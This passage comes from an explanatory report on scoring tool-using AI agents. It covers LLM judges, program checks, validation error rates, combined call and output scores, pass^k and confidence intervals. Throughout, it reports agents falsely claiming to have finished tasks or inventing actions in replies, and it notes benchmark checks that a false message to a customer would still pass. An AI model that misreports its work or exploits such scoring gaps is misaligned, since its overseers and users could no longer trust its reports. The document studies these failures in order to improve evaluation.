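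The check also covers only part of the problem. In a separate breakdown of the 40 disagreements between the judge and people, 18 (45%) were "hallucinated completions", in which the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished the task or had the necessary information, and the judge accepted this. In one such run, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information that belonged in it, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. For evaluating output quality, these 18 cases matter more than the three hallucinations missed in the narrower check.

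### When the reference is wrong or the evidence is cut

A judge could in principle notice that a reference answer is wrong. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Judges Follow the Reference*, using four judges that assess one argument of a tool call at a time. They gave the judges a written reference naming the expected value, then replaced only that value with a wrong one.

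On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often, depending on the judge and benchmark, and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. On a third benchmark, where the wrong values were generated by rules, the judges were less prone to accept them, but three of the four still rejected many more correct values.

Another test hid the evidence instead of changing it. A tool returned a list of eight entries, one of which contained the correct value, and the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of the list. When the correct entry was second, and therefore visible, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999. When it was last, AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than guessing. The judges tended to prefer a wrong value they could see to the correct one that had been cut off. When three of the judges could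 read the whole list, their AUROC rose to at least 0.98.

Ma and colleagues propose having a separate model read the full history and write the reference. This model doesn't see the proposed value, because models that did see it were more likely to name a wrong value as the expected one. The references brought all four judges back to at least 0.98 in the hidden-evidence test, but a mistake in a reference could mislead a judge as the swapped values did.

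These experiments don't test final answers. The largest judge of known size has 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. The mechanism could still affect output scores. A judge given "1628" as the reference might well reject $708, as the text check did. A faithfulness judge that is given only the start of a long tool result might reject a true claim that the end supports.

In *NEIGHBOR* (2026), which describes an agent for community services, an LLM judge and an expert scored the same 350 answers from seven systems. The judge was instructed to treat any detail missing from the reference as fabricated, whereas the expert accepted extra details that didn't contradict it. Answers from systems with tools contained many such details, like an office's opening hours. The judge scored these systems 0.99 to 1.95 points lower than the expert did, but its scores for systems without tools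 were within 0.42 points of the expert's.

The judge and the expert still ranked the systems similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But the expert ranked the full system first, while the judge gave it 5.80, lower than the 6.04 it gave a version that only searched documents. A developer who used only the judge would have picked the wrong system. Giving the judge the tool results and telling it to accept claims that those results support would address the cause.

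### Judging without the tool results

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures what a judge misses when it is given only the user's request and the agent's reply. The test set has 100 correct runs at a simulated support desk and 300 copies of those runs, each with one inserted fault. In 200 of the faulty copies, the reply is the same as in the correct run. For example, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check.

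A judge built on Qwen2.5-14B flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on their type. It couldn't have detected any of them, because its input was identical to the input for the correct run. It was simply flagging many correct replies too. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct versions flagged

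The model flagged none of these faults. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The judge did much worse on false statements in the reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented sentences, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge caught one of these sentences all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of the remaining 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the judge found all six steps correct and passed the run, although no tool result mentioned a subscription.

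A scorer therefore needs to see the observations to check faithfulness, but seeing them isn't always enough. A prompt that focuses on the procedure may leave the answer unchecked, which is a good reason to use separate prompts when scoring calls and outputs separately. Mohammadi didn't test a prompt dedicated to the reply, and the result is based on four sentences and one fairly small model.

Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the time without a measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them, none of the three verdicts had flagged the run. Voting across different models also didn't beat the best judge on LiveMCPBench, where ten judges voting together agreed with people on 77.9% of one Claude model's runs, compared with 81.1% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The weakest judge agreed with people on only 59.0%, so voting may still be useful when nobody knows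 which judge is best.

Evidence can also disappear when software summarises a run or when a specialised agent does part of the work. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026), judges assessed the same runs with and without such evidence. The experiment used seven models on four benchmarks covering the correctness and safety of agents' behaviour. Of the verdicts that were correct with the original record, 30.9% became wrong or turned into abstentions when another agent's work was hidden, and 20.3% did so when earlier history was removed.

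The prompt affected whether the judge gave a wrong verdict or abstained. When several tool operations appeared as one, a plain prompt turned 15.8% of the correct verdicts into wrong ones and 0.7% into abstentions. With a prompt that required the judge to identify its evidence, the figures were 10.6% and 24.0%. The second prompt lost more correct verdicts overall but turned fewer into wrong ones, which may be preferable if a person can review the abstentions.

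Sheshanarayana and Goli recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts by restoring the missing evidence, but some of that recovery came from simply asking again. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the evidence still hidden recovered 23% to 33%, while restoring the evidence exactly recovered 74% to 83%.

Judges can miss errors even when they have the full record. Advani tested whether five judges could distinguish real successes from failed runs that ended with a claim of success. AUROC never exceeded 0.65 across five prompts, even when the judges received the task's full specification. The test is hard because Advani selected the failures for their confident closing messages.

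*Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserted one error into each of 200 research reports and had judge models score both versions. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original higher in 47.5% of pairs. Equal scores counted as failures, so guessing would score below 50%, and a judge using a coarse scale could notice an error but still give both versions the same score. Still, the result suggests that an overall score is a poor way to find a single unsupported claim in a long report.

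### Length, position and a judge's own outputs

Judges that compare two outputs can respond to features unrelated to quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science news articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

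Bias explains only part of the 74%, because a longer summary can contain more useful information. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) partly controls for quality by using pairs that human annotators rated as equal. When a judge picked a winner anyway, it chose the longer response in 68.7% of cases. This matters for agents because a wordy report can look more thorough even when the observations don't support the extra text.

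To measure position bias, Zarei and colleagues showed the judges each pair of summaries in both orders. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Whenever a verdict flipped, at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so the layout affected whether the bias favoured the first or the second summary.

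Letting the judge call two summaries equal and adding a reflection step before the verdict reduced how often its verdict changed with the order of the summaries by 44% to 65%. This makes the judge more consistent, but Zarei and colleagues didn't measure whether its verdicts agreed better with people's. Scoring one output at a time avoids this form of position bias, although length can still affect the score.

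The evidence on whether judges prefer their own outputs is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this preference among models that judge images and text, but Zarei and colleagues found no overall preference in the one model they used as both writer and judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model might also rate its own text higher because the text is better. An evaluator needs an independent measure of quality to distinguish the two explanations, such as human labels or a program that checks the facts. Without one, the evaluator can at least score the outputs with judges from different model families and see whether the ranking changes.

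### Programs first, judges second

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose using programs for everything a program can check, and an LLM judge only for the rest. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, works in this order:

1. After each turn, a program checks the required facts, for example whether a file exists or a calendar event has the right date.
2. If a tool call fails, the agent can read the error and try again. The benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair.
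3. If every required check passes, an LLM judge can assess qualities such as clear communication and compliance with policy. It can't overrule a failed check.

The last rule prevents a confident message from making up for a missing refund. Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and experts reviewed all 420 runs:

| | Experts: succeeded | Experts: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Veritas: passed | 346 | 0 | 346 |
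| Tool-Veritas: failed | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Total | 365 | 55 | 420 |

The verdicts agreed in 401 cases (95.5%), and kappa was about 0.83. There were no false passes, but with only 55 failed runs, the actual false-pass rate could still be about 6%.

Vaghasiya and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, so these results aren't directly comparable with the audit of other benchmarks. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of scorer to the same runs. The results also provide little evidence about the LLM judge, because 348 runs passed the programmed checks and 346 passed overall, so at most two verdicts depended on the judge. An agent that makes the right change and then tells the user something false could still pass if the judge misses the false statement, as Mohammadi's judge usually did.

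The false fails also affected some models more than others. Tool-Veritas passed GPT-4o-mini on 58 tasks and Kimi-K2.6 on 61, but the experts accepted 64 from each. Tool-Veritas made no errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when overall agreement is high, the errors can be large enough to change a ranking.

A program makes errors repeatable and easier to trace, but the audit's $708 case shows that it doesn't make them rare, so someone still has to check the references.

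### How to validate a judge

Validation starts with a sample of saved runs that at least two people label independently. These people need to see the observations and, to label correctness, the gold observation. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a program based on the correct observations measured a rise in errors, and LLM judges detected only a fraction of that rise. The sample should resemble the runs the judge will score, and developers should set part of it aside while they adjust the judge's prompt.

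Agreement alone can hide the errors that matter most, so the evaluator should also report kappa and two error rates:

false-pass rate = failed runs that the judge passed / all failed runs
false-fail rate = successful runs that the judge failed / all successful runs

The counts above give these results:

| Scorer | Agreement (%) | Kappa | False-pass rate (%) | False-fail rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
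| LiveMCPBench's judge | 78.9 | 0.49 | 43 | 11 |
| Tool-Veritas | 95.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 5 |

If an evaluator scores correctness, faithfulness and instruction adherence separately, each score needs its own validation. *ParaAgent* (2026) validates a judge used in training this way, with 100 labelled runs. The judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. But these were "gold" runs, which may contain few bad answers, and the agreement figures don't separate bad answers accepted from good answers rejected. It is therefore unclear how many bad answers the judge would accept.

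The number of failures in the sample matters as much as its total size. If a judge wrongly passes 3 of 30 failed runs, its measured false-pass rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. When failures are rare, evaluators can label extra ones, or insert faults into correct outputs and calculate paired discrimination. Inserted faults should supplement natural ones.

With good estimates of both error rates, an evaluator can correct a measured pass rate:

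estimated true pass rate = (measured pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

Suppose a judge passes 20% of incorrect outputs and fails 10% of correct ones. An agent with a measured score of 62% then has an estimated true score of (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%, while an agent measured at 34% has an estimated true score of only 20%. The judge's errors raise the weaker agent's score by about 14 percentage points and the stronger agent's by about 2.

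This correction works only if the error rates apply to the agent being scored. LiveMCPBench's judge passed 43% of the failed Claude runs, but it passed only 30.5% of all runs by Qwen3-32B, so its false-pass rate for Qwen must have been lower. Claude's failures may have looked more like successes than Qwen's did. An evaluator who compares agents should therefore label some runs from each.

The last part of validation is to score the same saved runs several times. If the runs and criteria stay fixed, any variation in the scores comes from the judge. Writing new criteria for the same runs adds variation from the rubric, and running the agent again adds variation from the agent. These steps would separate the three sources of variation that are combined in the 23 LiveMCPBench scores.

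Repeated scoring can reveal instability that a single test misses, though it can't show whether a verdict is correct. When Ma and colleagues repeated 500 judgements with one of their judges, 497 stayed on the same side of the pass mark. Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, with random sampling off both times, and the reply-only judge gave the same verdict on only 289 of 400 runs. Evaluators should therefore repeat the validation after a software update, even if the model and prompt haven't changed.

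## How should the separate scores be combined and reported?

An evaluator who scores tool calls and outputs separately has at least two numbers for every run. Reporting them side by side keeps all the information but doesn't rank the agents. Combining them into a single score does rank the agents, but the ranking can change with the formula.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose each run gets a call score and an output score, both between 0 and 1. The evaluator can report the pair as it stands, average the two, multiply them, or use the call score as a gate, so that the output score counts only if the call score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, four invented runs look like this:

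| Run | Call | Output | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, misreported result | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong call, lucky guess | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One needless call in five, nearly perfect answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Two needless calls in five, perfect answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The average gives half marks to a run that reports a false temperature, because its call was right. The product and the gate both give that run zero, but they treat partial scores differently. The gate does not penalize small faults if the score stays above the threshold, but it gives zero to a score just below it, so the run with the perfect answer fails. Only the two separate scores distinguish a misreport from a lucky guess.

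GDP Labs' *AgentEvaluator* reports the individual scores with their average and product, so a developer can compare three of these rules on the same run. DeepEval's *AI Agent Evaluation Metrics* describes taking the minimum. If the developer lists the available tools, an LLM rates the agent's choice among them, and the tool score is the lower of that rating and the score for matching the expected tools. In Tool-Veritas, a failed program check acts as a gate that the judge can't overrule.

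### tau-bench's product and its successors

The best-known product is the reward in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Suppose a customer returns a lamp and asks how much the refund will be. One check compares the final database with a stored correct version, and another searches the agent's messages for the required information, here the amount:

reward = database check × information check

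The reward is the product of two checks, each scored 0 or 1, so it is 1 only if both pass. An agent that records the return but quotes the wrong amount gets 1 × 0 = 0. Both checks score outputs, the changed record and the message, so an agent that reaches the right record through a clumsy series of calls can still get 1. The product therefore doesn't combine invocation correctness with output quality.

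An error in any one check can also make the combined score wrong when the scores are multiplied. The run with the correct $708 answer failed only because of its text check, even though its database was right.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, expanded the two checks to five and let each task specify which ones count. The three new checks are:

- assertions about the final state, for example that a phone has service
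- statements about the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause
- action matching, which looks for every reference call in the record

When a task uses action matching, its reward depends partly on whether the agent's tool calls are correct. In the new telecom domain, where the agent helps customers repair their phone service, the reward depends only on assertions about the final state. An agent can therefore pass if it restores the service but gives a false explanation of the fault.

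In the airline and retail domains, a run still has to pass both original checks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports the pass rate for each check in these domains, along with the share of runs that pass both. MASEval's *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, also returns one reward with a breakdown by check.

A benchmark's checks can miss the main point of a task. EvalScope's *τ³-bench* page, which documents the latest version, shows an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a reservation that the rules don't allow them to cancel. According to the task file, the agent should refuse. But the reward depends only on the state of the database and on whether the agent gives the customer the required information, and the task lists none. An agent that left the reservation alone but told the customer it was cancelled would apparently pass.

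The latest version also adds a banking domain, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes. Agents search about 700 documents for the relevant policies and tools, and the reward depends only on the final database. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement contrasts this with judging how convincing the conversation sounds. As on most ThinkingBox tasks, a false message to the customer therefore does not lower the reward.

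A single average across these domains would therefore mix several definitions of success. An agent could raise its average by changing records more accurately while its messages to customers got worse.

### What two pass rates leave unknown

Suppose an agent's calls pass on 80% of runs and its outputs pass on 80%. If the failures fall on the same runs, both pass on 80%. If they fall on different runs, 20% + 20% = 40% of runs have a failure, and both pass on only 60%. For any two pass rates a and b:

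max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share with both right ≤ min(a, b)

Two invented agents, with 100 runs each, show the extremes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 60 |
| Only the call right | 0 | 20 |
| Only the output right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Average of the two pass rates | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the two pass rates gives 64% for both agents, which is wrong for both. The evaluator has to multiply the scores within each run and then average the results. In Guardian Agent Bench, too, the measured joint score was higher than the product of the two separate rates.

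The range widens with each additional score. If three scores are each 80%, anywhere from 40% to 80% of runs could have passed all three checks. For two scores, publishing the four counts in the table removes the uncertainty.

### What the toolkits measure

Developers often take these scores from a toolkit, where similar names can cover different calculations. This is a selection from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), DeepEval, Ragas and two cloud providers:

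| Toolkit | Metric | Scores the call? | Needs a reference? | Needs the observations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADK | Match with a reference sequence | Yes | Yes, the calls | No |
| ADK | Match with a stored response | No | Yes, the answer | No |
| ADK | Sentence-by-sentence hallucination check | No | No | Yes |
| DeepEval | Tool correctness | Yes | Yes, the expected tools | Only if it compares tool outputs |
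| DeepEval | Argument correctness | Yes | No | No |
| DeepEval | Task completion | No | No | Reads the run's trace |
| Ragas | Tool-call F1 | Yes | Yes, the calls | No |
| Ragas | Faithfulness | No | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Trajectory precision and recall | Yes | Yes, the calls | No |
| AWS | Faithfulness | No | No | Yes |

DeepEval's argument correctness scores the call without a reference by having an LLM judge decide whether the arguments follow from the request.

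Two products can also score the same call differently with the same metric. DeepEval's tool correctness metric compares only the tools' names by default, so a call for Manchester's temperature instead of London's gets a full score. GDP Labs uses the same metric but by default also compares arguments and tool outputs when the data include them, so the Manchester call fails. Even a correct call for London could fail there if the temperature has changed since someone recorded the reference.

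DeepEval defines tool correctness as the number of correctly used tools divided by the number of tools called. This is precision, so an agent that makes one of three required calls and no others scores 1. Its recall is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The formula for argument correctness divides correct parameters by tool calls. Taken literally, this would give one call with three correct parameters a score of 3, so the software presumably counts something slightly different.

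Faithfulness scores differ too, because DeepEval accepted claims that the context neither supported nor contradicted, and Ragas doesn't.

Default values can also distort a combined score. DeepEval gives an agent a plan quality score of 1 if the record contains no plan. A developer who averaged this score with the other metrics would reward agents for not writing down their plans.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

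An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two measures summarise k attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do. If an evaluator has recorded n attempts, of which c succeeded, the usual estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

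C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. Four attempts at a task form six possible pairs. If three of the attempts succeed, three of the pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The two measures can separate agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose Agent C always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, while Agent D has an even chance on every task:

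| | Average success | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent D | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as code with a good test suite, while pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt. The names are easy to confuse, and EvalScope's page calls its aggregation pass@k in one place and "pass_hat_k" in another.

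On τ-Knowledge's banking tasks, the best average was 25.52%, from GPT-5.2, and no system's pass^4 exceeded 13.40% (13 of the 97 tasks). If all tasks were equally hard, an average of 25.52% would give a pass^4 of 0.4% (0.2552⁴). The successes must therefore be concentrated on a small set of tasks that the agent passes repeatedly.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has studied consistency across more models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 tau-bench airline tasks, having left out 24 tasks with known errors. They define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of:

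(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Three models scored as follows on the airline tasks, according to HAL's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed every time |
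|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.829 | 5 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.795 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.761 | 7 | 1 to 3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, which fit three attempts per task, although Rabanser and colleagues describe five. Each step between the models' consistency scores is only one task. Claude 3 Haiku is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5 because it fails most tasks every time, so a consistency score means little without the accuracy score.

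The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

Agents also tended to choose similar types of action on each attempt but in different orders. A call score that requires an exact order will therefore vary more between attempts than one that accepts any order, even if the outputs are equally good.

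### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

For one attempt at each of n tasks, the standard error of a pass rate p is approximately:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Repeating tasks adds less information than adding new ones, because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. GPT-5.5's 79.5% comes from 26 tasks with three attempts each. Treating these as 78 independent results would give a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 26 averages, gives a margin of about 14 points.

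Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Retail* page uses the term "confidence intervals" for the ranges between the lowest and highest scores across runs. A confidence interval normally narrows as the evaluator adds runs, but these ranges can only widen or stay the same. They also do not reflect the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks is 19 points. If their results were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would be about −3 to 41 points. But both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison, which uses only the tasks where their results differ, may be more precise.

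Suppose Agent E passes 80 of 100 tasks and Agent F passes 70, with one attempt each:

| | Only E passes | Only F passes | E's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They find the same tasks hard | 10 | 0 | 10 points | 4 to 16 |
| Their results are unrelated | 24 | 14 | 10 points | −2 to 22 |

If b is the number of tasks that only E passes and c the number that only F passes, the standard error of the lead is:

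√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The lead is the same in both rows, but only the first gives clear evidence that E is better. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from the published pass rates and needs the results for each task, which Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page provides for 31 systems.

Comparing agents on several scores also raises the chance of finding a false difference. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator compares them on five independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false difference, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the deciding score before seeing the results.

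### One headline number or separate scores?

A developer choosing between two agents needs a rule for when one makes better tool calls and the other produces better outputs. A headline score provides that rule, and fixing it in advance keeps people from picking whichever score favours their preferred agent. It also gives release decisions a clear pass mark.

But very different failures can get the same headline score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, analysed runs from a set of 21,730 that covered nine models and nine benchmarks. They point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Headline scores can also leave out problems in successful runs. On two of the benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task.

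Separate scores help a developer decide what to fix. Kapoor and colleagues found that in more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction. Better tool calls alone wouldn't fix those answers, but overall accuracy counts them the same as failures caused by a bad search.

Averaging many measures into one score can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.70 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.89, a much smaller gap than the one in their accuracy. Haiku's robustness is 0.98 because the measure compares accuracy under altered conditions with the agent's own normal accuracy, which has little room to fall when the agent rarely succeeds.

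Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average and treat it as a hard constraint, since good behaviour on 99% of runs could otherwise hide a catastrophe on the remaining 1%. The same reasoning applies to tool calls. A missing identity check before a refund should be a gate that fails the run regardless of the answer. A needless search usually shouldn't fail the run, because it may only make it slower.

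A sensible headline score is the share of runs in which the output is right and the agent breaks no essential rule. The counts of right and wrong calls and outputs can go below it, with separate scores for faithfulness and instruction adherence. For an agent that handles each request once, pass^k should be included there too.

The pass mark depends on who sees the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. If a company requires 90% success before letting an agent issue refunds unsupervised, 92 successes out of 100 aren't enough to show that the agent qualifies, because the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 85% to 96%.
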